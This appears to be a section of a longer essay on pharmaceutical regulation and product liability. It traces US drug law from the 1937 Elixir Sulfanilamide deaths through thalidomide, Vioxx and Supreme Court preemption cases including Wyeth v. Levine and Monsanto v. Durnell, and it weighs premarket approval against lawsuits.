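Samuel Massengill, the owner, pleaded guilty. TIME's *Massengill Pays* (1938) reports that he was fined $16,800, while the official notice of judgment in the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide* records a fine of $9,300. These were probably separate cases, because the two fines add up to about the $26,000 total that EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* describes as the maximum the law allowed.

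Private suits cost him far more than the government's fines, and they did so within months. TIME reported that families had already collected over $150,000, and EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* puts the eventual total at more than half a million dollars, nearly twenty times the fines and roughly $5,000 for each death.

Most of Shavell's considerations favoured liability in this case. The victims could identify the manufacturer and were likely to sue, and the company had money to pay them. But the company did not know that its product was poisonous, and Massengill said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." A few inexpensive animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. A firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers, but only a weak one if it does not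 suspect any.

One company's carelessness does not show whether liability made other companies test their drugs, because nobody can count the poisonings that careful firms avoided. But Walter Campbell, who led the FDA, argued that the problem went beyond one company. He pointed to dinitrophenol, which was still causing deaths and blindness years after it went on sale, and warned that manufacturers were introducing new and little-tested drugs almost daily.

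### The 1938 and 1962 laws

A bill to replace the 1906 Act had stalled in Congress. The deaths hastened its passage as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, with an added section requiring manufacturers to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the manufacturer could go ahead, so a slow or overworked agency would let a drug through by default.

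Thalidomide, a sedative sold in West Germany from 1957 and later in many other countries, tested this system in the early 1960s. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and it caused severe malformations, especially of the limbs, in thousands of children. In 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each incomplete application restarted the review period. At first she was concerned about nerve damage in adults. The application was still pending when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to birth defects in late 1961.

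Ballentine credits the 1938 law with saving the country from a disaster like those in Germany and England. That is largely right, although some American babies were harmed. The company had given thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors for supposed trials, which the law barely controlled. The law gave a sceptical official the power to delay the sale, but it did not lead anyone to discover the danger before patients were harmed. The evidence came from patients in other countries during the delay.

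Congress responded with the Drug Amendments of 1962, which revived another stalled bill. A company now needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug, whereas before it could go ahead if the FDA did not object. It also had to prove that the drug worked, and the FDA gained much more control over trials in people. The requirement to prove effectiveness went beyond the lesson of thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. One can still defend it on safety grounds, because no risk is worth taking for a drug that does nothing, and a patient who relies on such a drug may go without one that works.

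The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, and doctors' testimonials do not qualify. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026) explains that this evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled studies, including studies in patients, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims.

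### How a drug reaches the market today

After laboratory and animal studies, a company must send the FDA an Investigational New Drug application, with its animal results and toxicity data, before it tests a drug in people. According to Ohio State University's *Drug Development Process*, the company cannot recruit anyone until 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or until it has met the agency's requests. The FDA's main drug centre received over 3,000 of these applications in 2025. In June 2026 the agency proposed a pilot scheme in which outside institutions would help companies develop and review plans for first human trials, according to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*.

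Trials then usually go through three phases. In phase 1, researchers look for a tolerable dose, typically in healthy volunteers. In phase 2, they give the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it appears to work and what side effects it has. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or another treatment in 300 to 3,000 people, which provides most of the safety data. *Examining the Journey of a New Drug from Discovery to FDA Approval*, an article from the clinical trials company Vial, estimates that 70% of drugs pass phase 1 and 33% of those pass phase 2. FDA's *Step 3* says that 25–30% of drugs move on from phase 3. At these rates, about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get past phase 3.

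If the results are good enough, the company submits an application with all its animal and human data. The FDA first decides whether the application is fit to review. In February 2026 it refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine because the main trial had not compared it with what the agency regarded as the best available care. Moderna's chief executive said officials had agreed to the trial's design beforehand. A week later the FDA reversed its decision on condition that Moderna run a further study in older adults after approval, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*.

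Once the FDA accepts an application for a wholly new drug, it aims to decide within ten months, or six if the drug gets priority. Reviewers may consult a committee of outside experts, who usually discuss the evidence in public and vote, but the FDA need not follow their advice. The FDA either approves the drug or sends the company a letter listing what is missing. Companies pay fees that fund much of this work, and in return the FDA commits to deadlines. It met all ten of its review goals for applications received in fiscal year 2024 and was on course to meet eight of ten for the following year, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*.

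FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that the main drug centre approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, 44 of them by the target date and 39 (85%) at the first attempt. The 85% figure leaves out drugs that the agency turned down and has not yet approved. Among all applications filed in fiscal 2024, the first-attempt approval rate was 76% for priority drugs and 68% for the rest. A company that reaches this stage is therefore likely to succeed, because most drugs that fail are dropped earlier.

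Approval often comes with conditions, such as warnings on the label, limits on who may prescribe the drug, or further studies. Under accelerated approval, introduced in 1992, the FDA can accept an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company then runs a trial to confirm that patients do better. Eleven of the new drugs approved in 2025 took this route, according to RTTNews' *Novel Drugs Approved By The FDA In 2025*.

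Monitoring continues after approval because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in trials, there is about a 74% chance that none of them will die from it. Among the first million users, it would kill about 100. The FDA collects reports of side effects and can require new warnings or withdraw its approval, though companies often remove a dangerous drug themselves. Patients can also sue over harm from approved drugs, as they did over the painkiller Vioxx.

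Estimates of how long a drug takes to develop vary with the starting point. The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process* gives a total of 12 to 17 years, with about six years for discovery, two to three for preclinical work, four to seven for trials and six to twelve months for the FDA's review. Friends of Cancer Research's *Drug Approval Process* gives an average of 8.5 years from the laboratory to approval. On The Scientist's figures, the FDA's review takes only about 5% of the total, so speeding it up can save little time compared with requiring less evidence.

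### One trial or two

For decades the FDA generally expected two successful trials, because a single trial can succeed by chance. With the usual statistical threshold, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial, or 250 in 10,000. Its chance of appearing to work in two independent trials is 2.5% of 2.5%, or about 6 in 10,000.

A second trial also screens out some drugs that work. In an invented example that ignores any evidence besides the trials, 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time.

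| Requirement | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|
| One successful trial | 90 | about 23 |
| Two successful trials | 81 | fewer than 1 |

With one trial, a fifth of the approved drugs are useless. The second trial removes almost all of them, but it also rejects nine drugs that work and delays the other 81. If half of the candidates worked instead of a tenth, one trial would approve 450 working drugs and only about 13 useless ones, so the case for a second trial would be much weaker. The right amount of evidence therefore depends on how much researchers already know about how a drug works.

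Congress recognised this in 1997, when it expressly allowed the FDA to rely on one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as data on the drug's mechanism or results from related drugs. The exception became common. In 2024, 66% of new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient not previously approved) relied on a single trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) linked 6,763 studies to the novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, approvals were most often based on one study.

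In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced in a medical journal that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default requirement for approval. They argued that two badly designed trials can offer false assurance, and that each pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million. Deva Puranam objected that the policy would allow outlier results to pass for breakthroughs. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, expected few additional single-trial approvals but thought companies would gain bargaining power, because the FDA would now have to explain why it wanted a second trial, whereas before companies had to persuade it that one was enough.

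Both officials had left by mid-May. In June the FDA issued a revised draft of its guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which explains how a company can rely on one trial but leaves the legal standard unchanged. Lawyers disagree about whether the draft makes one trial the default. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reads it that way, while Mondaq finds no explicit endorsement of that policy. Both agree that a single trial is now a normal route to approval. A company relying on one trial will generally need either strong confirmatory evidence or a "highly persuasive" trial, meaning one with a clinically meaningful benefit, strong statistics, consistent results and little missing data.

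The guidance is a draft and will not bind the FDA even when final. The agency's leadership has also been unstable. BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* reports that at least ten people held the top posts at the two main review centres between the start of 2025 and May 2026, and that some 3,500 staff were lost in early 2025. In December 2026 the health department named Sara Brenner acting commissioner after the previous acting head resigned (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Officials can change how much proof they demand under a licensing law even when the law itself stays the same for decades.

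### What approval does that lawsuits cannot

Approval puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983), an essay critical of the system, distinguishes agencies that set standards for existing activities from those that screen new ones. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, which causes cancer, because the regulator had not shown a significant risk. According to Huber, an agency that screens products can win a similar case by proving "its complete ignorance about the hazard involved", since the applicant has to show that the product is acceptable. The EPA lost its asbestos ban in 1991 under a law that placed the burden of proof on the agency.

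Requiring approval also makes companies produce evidence that might not otherwise exist. A plaintiff can obtain a company's records through discovery, but Massengill had no toxicity tests to disclose. Liability can discourage research, because a study that reveals a danger becomes evidence against the company if it keeps selling the drug. A company that needs approval cannot profit from staying ignorant, because it cannot sell the drug without the study. Advocates of requiring approval before frontier AI is released hope for the same effect.

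The 1962 requirement that drugs be proven effective showed how much doctors had not known. The FDA applied it to drugs it had cleared since 1938, with help from expert panels of the National Academy of Sciences, and eventually found about three in ten of more than 3,000 products ineffective. Patients had bought the ineffective ones for years, but few could have sued successfully, because someone who fails to recover can seldom prove that a better drug would have cured them.

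Finally, approval can stop a dangerous drug before its first sale. The search for the elixir recovered about 98% of it, but more than 100 people died from taking it. Damages could not undo those deaths, however promptly the company paid. Premarket approval therefore addresses irreparable harm and missing knowledge more than firms' inability to pay damages.

### Drug lag

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of what the 1962 law cost. He used earlier trends in the drug market to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. Companies introduced about 40 new chemical entities a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards, and he attributed the whole decline to the law. He found little evidence that the drugs introduced after the law were more effective than earlier ones, judging partly by how well their sales held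 up. He concluded that the law cost consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that many useful drugs reached British patients first. Critics of the FDA called this delay the drug lag and argued that it killed people whom the drugs would have saved.

Defenders of the law replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. Companies in Britain also produced fewer new drugs per pound of research spending in the 1960s, before Britain had adopted a comparable law. But the British decline was smaller, and the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas concluded in 1978 that American regulation had substantially raised the cost of developing a drug. Their comparison suggests that Peltzman was right about the direction of the effect but overstated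 its size.

Another reply was that Peltzman's count gives a trivial variant the same weight as a major advance. If the law mainly discouraged useless drugs, a fall in the total would be a success. The FDA's review of older drugs supports this reply only in part, because it covered many combinations and variants that Peltzman did not count as new chemicals. Neither the number of drugs nor the proportion that are effective measures what patients gained or lost, and researchers cannot observe the drugs that companies never developed.

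The drug lag protected Americans from thalidomide, which complicates the case against delay. But a country gains from waiting only if others go first, and the United States now usually goes first. Of the 46 novel drugs the FDA approved in 2025, it approved 32 (70%) before any other country did. The old gap between the United States and other countries has therefore largely closed or reversed, at least for drugs that the FDA approves. This figure doesn't show how much sooner those drugs would have arrived under a looser system, because other rich countries require trials too.

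### Harm that nobody sees

An official who approves a dangerous drug will face identifiable victims. After the elixir killed her daughter, a mother wrote to President Roosevelt about the death and asked him to prevent such sales. Patients who die while a good drug awaits approval usually do not know that it exists, and nor do their families. Yet a one-year delay to a drug that would save 1,000 people a year would cause about ten times as many deaths as the elixir did.

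Officials thus have more reason to fear a bad approval than a needless delay. Kelsey received a presidential award for holding up thalidomide, but an official who approved an ordinary drug a year early would be unlikely to receive one. This imbalance can change. In the late 1980s people with AIDS knew exactly which experimental drugs they were waiting for, and their protests helped bring about faster routes to approval. Under the 2026 draft guidance, reviewers are to weigh uncertainty about a drug's effectiveness against the risk of delaying one that works, at least for severe or rare diseases and those without good treatments.

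Lawsuits have a similar bias. A patient injured by a drug can sue its manufacturer, but no one can sue over a death that occurred because a company never developed a drug. Replacing approval with liability would still leave out these invisible losses, but it would let a company sell a drug while doubts remained, if the company accepted the risk of being sued.

### Are gatekeepers harder on new risks?

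Huber complained more broadly that American law treats new risks more harshly than old ones. Congress set standards for cars and coal plants but required licences for aircraft and nuclear plants. Because the burden of proof differs, a product of uncertain safety is allowed if it is old but not if it is new. Laws on existing hazards also tend to limit the cost to industry. Huber noted that the Supreme Court upheld a cotton-dust standard under which, by the regulator's estimate, 15% of textile workers would still develop lung disease.

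Huber thought legislators preferred this arrangement because cleaning up an existing industry angers owners and customers, whereas the people who lose from a missing product don't know it. This could increase the overall danger, since people keep using the older, riskier product. When the FDA banned a type of plastic bottle because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink, it could not legally consider the tens of thousands of people injured each year by exploding glass bottles. Huber proposed that a single agency compare all the products that could replace one another and judge them by similar rules.

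The argument explains part of what happened with asbestos, which was already in wide use when Congress began to regulate chemicals and so was never screened. But it depends on Huber's claim that new products are "almost uniformly safer than the old ones they replace". The elixir is a counterexample, because it replaced tablets and powder that doctors had used safely. A regulator comparing it with those tablets would have needed the same toxicity tests that a licensing agency requires.

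The bottle example also fits drugs less well than it fits packaging and food additives. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, so it can approve a cancer drug that would be too toxic to allow as a sweetener. It does not generally require a new drug to be better than existing ones, although Moderna's dispute shows it may care which treatment a trial uses for comparison.

Huber's point about cost is harder to answer. If licensing tests for a pesticide cost $20 million and the manufacturer expects to make $19 million from it, nobody will submit it for review, however safe it is. Screening therefore favours products with large markets, such as drugs for common diseases. When Huber wrote, Congress had just passed the Orphan Drug Act to subsidise and simplify the approval of drugs for rare diseases. In 2025, 23 of the FDA's 46 novel drug approvals had orphan status. High prices and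 scientific progress also contributed, but the orphan share shows that a government can offset much of this bias without giving up approval before sale.

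## Vioxx and Wyeth v. Levine: what lawsuits add after a drug is approved

An approved drug can still harm patients in ways its trials missed. Those patients can sue, and the manufacturer usually replies that the FDA already judged the drug safe enough to sell. Suits over the painkiller Vioxx produced much of the evidence on what litigation adds to approval. In Wyeth v. Levine, a case about the nausea drug Phenergan, the Supreme Court settled how far approval protects the manufacturer.

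### Vioxx

Merck, an American drug company, designed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and its annual sales were $2.5 billion, according to Health Imaging.

Merck tested the claim about stomachs in a trial called VIGOR, published in 2000. Researchers randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to take a high dose of Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen, and followed them for a median of nine months. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and intestinal problems. But 0.4% of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. Because VIGOR had no placebo group, it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation. Vioxx's label did not mention the finding until April 2002, about two years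 after the results came in.

Evidence that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and stroke came from APPROVe, a trial testing whether the drug stopped bowel polyps from returning. Researchers gave 2,586 people with a history of polyps either Vioxx or a placebo. Over roughly three years, 46 people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patients per year, so people on Vioxx had 1.92 times the risk. The safety monitors recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004 without an FDA order.

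An early analysis linked Vioxx to more than 27,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States from 1999 through 2003, according to Health Imaging. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that there were 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease over the drug's whole time on the American market. Their estimate applies the risks seen in trials to millions of ordinary patients, so it is far from exact. Even the lower figure of 27,000 is far larger than the toll of the 1937 elixir disaster.

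The trials before approval had little chance of detecting that Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes. If 1,000 patients took the drug for three months each, about two would have a heart attack or stroke anyway at the rates in the APPROVe trial, and the drug would cause about two more. Nobody could distinguish two extra cases from chance. Reports from doctors were not much help either. A doctor who sees a rare deformity or sudden kidney failure may suspect a new medicine, but has less reason to suspect one after a heart attack, which is common among the older people who take painkillers.

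### Why a solvent company was not deterred

Merck was easy to identify and could pay large damages, so two of the usual reasons that liability fails did not apply. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion, about two years of Vioxx sales, to settle about 27,000 lawsuits, although it had won most of the cases that reached a jury.

The settlement was small compared with the estimated harm. Graham told the Senate in 2004 that 30% to 40% of those affected had probably died. The lowest figures in his ranges imply about 26,000 deaths, so the settlement comes to less than $190,000 per death even if survivors received nothing. American regulators at the time generally valued preventing a death at $5 million or more. If at least that many people died, Merck paid less than 4% of the cost of their deaths by that measure.

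Part of the reason is that a plaintiff has to prove that the drug more likely than not caused the injury. In APPROVe, 48% of the events among Vioxx users (0.72 of every 1.50) would not have happened without the drug. On that figure alone, every user who sued would narrowly lose, even though Vioxx had caused nearly half of their heart attacks and strokes. If the drug had raised the risk slightly more, every user could have won, including the half it had not harmed. Plaintiffs can offer other evidence, such as a high dose or an otherwise healthy heart, and juries do not apply the arithmetic mechanically. Still, a company that expects its product to make a common disease more common can expect to avoid paying for much of the harm, which has the same effect as a low probability of suit in Shavell's model.

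Fear of lawsuits may have hastened the withdrawal of Vioxx and, as with the elixir, nobody can count the harms it prevented elsewhere. But more than four years passed between the first strong warning and the withdrawal, and during that time neither the threat of damages nor FDA oversight led to a trial designed to measure the risk to the heart.

### What discovery revealed

The lawsuits gave outsiders access to Merck's internal documents. Plaintiffs' lawyers subpoenaed a July 2000 memorandum that led the *New England Journal of Medicine* to announce in December 2005 that the published VIGOR article had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, and that at least two of its authors had known of them before the article was final. The authors replied that these heart attacks had occurred after the trial's cut-off date. Including them, there were 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen.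 The FDA already had this information, so the disclosure only corrected the published account that doctors had read.

A more serious discovery concerned trials of whether Vioxx could slow or prevent Alzheimer's disease. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive*, compared Merck's internal analyses with what the company told the FDA and published. In April 2001 Merck's own statisticians found that 34 of 1,069 patients assigned to Vioxx had died, compared with 12 of 1,078 on placebo, a rate nearly three times as high. The safety report that Merck sent the FDA in July counted only deaths that occurred while patients were taking the drug or shortly after they stopped. This method misses people who stop taking a drug because it has made them ill and die a month later, and it made the difference between the two groups look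 smaller.

Doctors got even less information from the journal articles on the two trials, published in 2004 and 2005. HealthDay reported that both articles described Vioxx as "well tolerated" and included no statistical analysis of the deaths.

In a companion paper in the same issue of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Joseph Ross and three colleagues found that Merck employees often drafted articles about Vioxx and then recruited academics to appear as first authors. Of 72 review articles about the drug, only half disclosed Merck's sponsorship or whether the author had received money from the company. Ross and his colleagues had access to the documents as paid consultants to the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to The Rheumatologist. They therefore had an interest in what the documents showed, although Merck itself had written them. Merck denied any wrongdoing, according to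 Our Bodies Ourselves' *More Controversy Surrounding Merck and Vioxx*.

Vioxx is stronger evidence of the value of discovery than asbestos, because a capable regulator supervised the drug throughout. The FDA reviewed it, asked for data and in December 2001 raised questions about the deaths, yet lawyers and their experts found an analysis that the FDA should have received promptly. Lawyers with a large case and a court order can spend years reading one company's files, while an agency that oversees thousands of products depends largely on what companies choose to send it.

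But discovery came too late to help the people who took Vioxx. Few patients sue until they suspect a drug, and most suspected Vioxx only after the withdrawal. The two papers appeared in 2008, more than three years after the drug left the market.

Regulation can obtain some of the same information sooner. Psaty and Kronmal explain that since October 2007, federal law has required companies to register their phase 2 to phase 4 trials of new drugs and submit the results to a public database, so that they cannot publish only the favourable ones. This requirement would have made the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials harder to overlook. It does not cover internal emails, drafts or unreported analyses, which are often the only evidence of what a company knew.

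### *Wyeth v. Levine*

Diana Levine, a professional musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a severe migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant gave her Phenergan, made by Wyeth, for the nausea. Phenergan causes gangrene if it gets into an artery. The assistant injected it by IV push, directly into what should have been a vein, but the drug reached an artery. Surgeons amputated Levine's hand and then her forearm.

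Staff can almost eliminate the danger by adding the drug to a saline drip, because the saline won't flow properly if the needle is in the wrong place. The label warned of gangrene and amputation if the drug entered an artery and said a drip was usually preferable, but it did not say to avoid IV push. Levine settled with the clinic and sued Wyeth for failing to warn adequately. Following the usual American rule, the trial judge told the jury that it could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA rules, but that compliance did not prove the warning adequate. The jury awarded Levine $7.4 million.

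Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of the label preempted the claim, meaning that federal law displaced the state law it was based on. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

Wyeth first argued that it could not obey both the jury and the FDA, because a company generally needs the agency's permission to change a label. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, replied that an exception lets a company add or strengthen a warning once it files an application, without waiting for approval, if it has new information or a new analysis of old data. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, which Wyeth could have analysed. The FDA might later have rejected the change, but the Court would not assume so without "clear evidence". Until 2007 the agency could not order a company to revise a label, and the law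 had always made the manufacturer responsible for keeping its warnings up to date.

Wyeth's second argument was that juries would obstruct Congress's plan to leave labelling to experts. The majority found historical evidence against this. The first version of the 1938 Act would have let injured consumers sue under federal law, but witnesses told Congress this was unnecessary because consumers could already sue under state law. Congress expressly preempted state requirements for medical devices in 1976 but never did so for prescription drugs. The FDA had described state suits as complementary to its work until 2006, when it declared in the preamble to a labelling rule that its approval set both a minimum and a maximum standard for labelling. The FDA had not consulted the states or explained the reversal, and the Court gave its new view no weight.

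Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Antonin Scalia, thought the jury had overruled a decision the FDA had already made. The agency had discussed this method of injection with Wyeth since 1975, cited medical literature on it when proposing new wording in 1987, and chosen to keep it as an option with warnings. By his account, the assistant who injected Levine ignored six of those warnings, and he suggested that a seventh would have made no difference. He said she injected twice the recommended dose into the inside of the elbow, where arteries lie close to veins, and continued when Levine complained of burning pain.

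The majority replied that the FDA had never considered and rejected a stronger warning about IV push. The correspondence between Wyeth and the FDA suggests a slow, distracted review more than a careful weighing of risks and benefits. Wyeth applied to update the label in 1981 and sent revised wording in 1988. The FDA did not respond until 1996, when it told Wyeth to keep the existing text about arteries, and it approved the application in 1998. Alito's point about causation is harder to dismiss, but even a careful clinician using IV push will occasionally hit an artery. An instruction to use a drip could remove nearly all of that risk, which would remain if the label only urged care.

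According to the dissent, an FDA official said at the 1975 meeting that the agency's concern about IV push had come from malpractice suits. This supports the other side, because it means lawsuits against doctors had alerted the regulator to the danger 25 years before Levine's injury.

### Devices and generic drugs

Levine could sue partly because Phenergan was a drug rather than a medical device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery during an operation. The FDA had approved the catheter before sale, and the 1976 law on medical devices bars states from imposing requirements that differ from federal ones. The Court held that the bar extends to damages claims, since a jury that finds a device unsafe in effect requires a different design. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in dissent that the FDA reviews new drugs at least as rigorously as devices.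 The outcomes therefore differed because Congress wrote the two laws differently, not because the FDA reviews devices more thoroughly. Among devices, however, the thoroughness of review does matter. Many are sold without full premarket approval because they resemble an older device, and patients can often still sue over those.

Wyeth lost because of an exception that does not apply to generic drugs, whose manufacturers must copy the brand-name label. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held 5–4 that patients cannot sue generic manufacturers for inadequate warnings, because the manufacturers cannot strengthen warnings on their own. *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) extended this to claims about a drug's design. Karen Bartlett had lost much of her skin and most of her sight after taking Mutual's generic painkiller, and a jury had awarded her $21 million. The Court overturned the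 award because Mutual could not legally change the drug's formula or label. It rejected the argument that Mutual could have obeyed both federal and state law by not selling the drug.

About nine in ten American prescriptions are for generics, so these two rulings block many more potential claims than *Levine* allows. The results are also arbitrary, because if the clinic had stocked the generic version of Phenergan, Levine's claim against the generic's manufacturer over the warning would have failed. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic companies update their own warnings, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018.

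*Levine* left open who decides whether there is clear evidence that the FDA would have refused a warning. The Supreme Court answered that question in *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), in which more than 500 patients claimed that Merck's bone drug Fosamax had caused unusual thigh fractures. Merck had proposed a warning, and the FDA had rejected its wording. The Court held that a judge must decide, and that the company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA told the company it would not approve one. A company that withholds data therefore loses the defence. Plaintiffs who need internal documents to prove the withholding must get far enough into the case for discovery.

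### Roundup and *Monsanto v. Durnell*

The Court applied *Riegel* to pesticides in 2026. John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued Roundup's manufacturer, Monsanto, for not warning that the main ingredient, glyphosate, could cause cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million. The EPA has licensed Roundup since 1974 and has repeatedly concluded that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified it as a probable human carcinogen in 2015.

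In June, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Missouri decision in *Monsanto Company v. John L. Durnell* (2026) and sent the case back to the state court. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. According to Hjelmaas in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, the seven justices in the majority reasoned that a manufacturer must use the label the EPA approved and may not change it without permission. The approved label for Roundup has no cancer warning, so they concluded that a duty under Missouri law to add one is both additional and different.

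Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued that the majority had picked the wrong federal requirement. The pesticide law forbids selling a product with inadequate warnings, and EPA registration is no defence. In her view, Missouri law adds nothing because it requires the same thing. The majority answered that this provision concerns the EPA's own enforcement, and that comparing the two laws at such a general level ignores the agency's specific decision about cancer. The justices also disagreed about whether Monsanto could have added a warning without the EPA's prior approval, much as the Court had disagreed about Wyeth.

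The vote crossed party lines, with two of the Court's three liberals joining the majority and Gorsuch, a conservative, dissenting. Preemption protects businesses but also takes power from the states. *Solicitor General Urges Review of FIFRA Preemption* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, had predicted that conservatives would not vote as a bloc.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. National Law Review's *SCOTUS* describes it as covering warnings the EPA has not required, "at least where EPA has affirmatively evaluated the risk", which leaves some doubt about dangers the agency never studied. The law firm Dechert expects the ruling to help companies in other industries, including makers of over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics, whose laws contain similar preemption clauses. But the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Levine* that Congress expressly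 preserved product liability suits for both, so the ruling may change less there than Dechert suggests. Prescription drugs have no such preemption clause, and *Levine* still governs them.

### Experts, juries and old approvals

The main argument for preemption is that a jury sees only the person who was hurt. Alito wrote in *Levine* that patients who benefit from a drug are not in court, and that for the plaintiff the risk is no longer a probability. He listed cancer drugs more dangerous than Phenergan whose labels allow IV push. One is a form of mustard gas, and a jury judging its risks after a terrible injury might undervalue the lives it saves. KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026) reports that Monsanto's lawyer made the same point, telling the justices that a single Missouri jury should not second-guess the EPA.

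Manufacturers who fear lawsuits may also warn about every possible risk. Users then stop reading labels or avoid a product that would have helped them. CropLife America, which represents pesticide companies, described this as the harm from "crying wolf", according to Capital Press' *Supreme Court won't review lawsuit over pesticide cancer risk labeling*. As with drugs that companies never develop, nobody can sue over the lost benefit. *Levine* partly addresses this concern because it still allows the FDA to reject warnings that the agency considers misleading.

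Companies also complain of being regulated twice. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, objects to paying damages under state law for doing what federal law requires. Legal Newsline's *SCOTUS takes closer look at Roundup suits; Bayer encouraged* cites a law firm's count of nearly 100,000 Roundup claims settled by mid-2025 and about 67,000 pending. Bayer said it had won 17 of the last 25 trials. Some of the variation in verdicts arises because plaintiffs differ in how much they sprayed and what else might have caused their cancer. But whether glyphosate can cause cancer at all is the same question in every case, and putting it to dozens of juries is an expensive way to seek an answer.

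Critics of preemption argue that an approval reflects what an agency knew at the time. The EPA has to review each pesticide only once every 15 years. The majority in *Durnell* replied that companies must report new evidence in the meantime, that anyone can petition the agency, and that courts can review its response. The delays over Phenergan's label show how slow a similar system can be.

Agencies also lack the staff to follow every product after approval. The majority in *Levine* noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and cited several official reviews that found its safety work underfunded. Manufacturers know more than the FDA about their own products, especially after sales begin. The majority thought state suits "uncover unknown drug hazards" and give companies a reason to disclose risks promptly. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed but added that suits may sometimes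 raise prices beyond what patients can afford. He suggested that the FDA could issue specific regulations stating which of its labeling requirements are a maximum that states cannot exceed.

Vioxx and Roundup support opposite sides of this argument. Merck had an analysis of deaths that the FDA did not, so a lawsuit could reveal information new to the regulator. The EPA had studied glyphosate and cancer for decades, and the dispute was mostly about how to interpret evidence available to both sides. The best case for preemption therefore covers only dangers that the agency has specifically considered with all the company's data. *Albrecht* comes close to requiring this for brand-name drugs. *Riegel* extends preemption further, because approval of a device displaces state claims without any inquiry into whether the FDA considered the hazard that injured the patient.

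Agencies' opinions are a poor guide to preemption because they change with the administration. The FDA reversed its position in 2006. In 2022, the federal government told the Supreme Court that federal law did not bar states from requiring cancer warnings on pesticides, and in December 2025 it told the Court the opposite.

### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

A law Michigan passed in 1995 barred patients from suing a drug's manufacturer if the FDA had approved the drug and its label. Michigan residents who had heart attacks after taking Vioxx therefore generally could not recover damages from Merck, while people in neighbouring Ohio could. The legislature repealed the immunity in 2023, and the repeal took effect in 2024.

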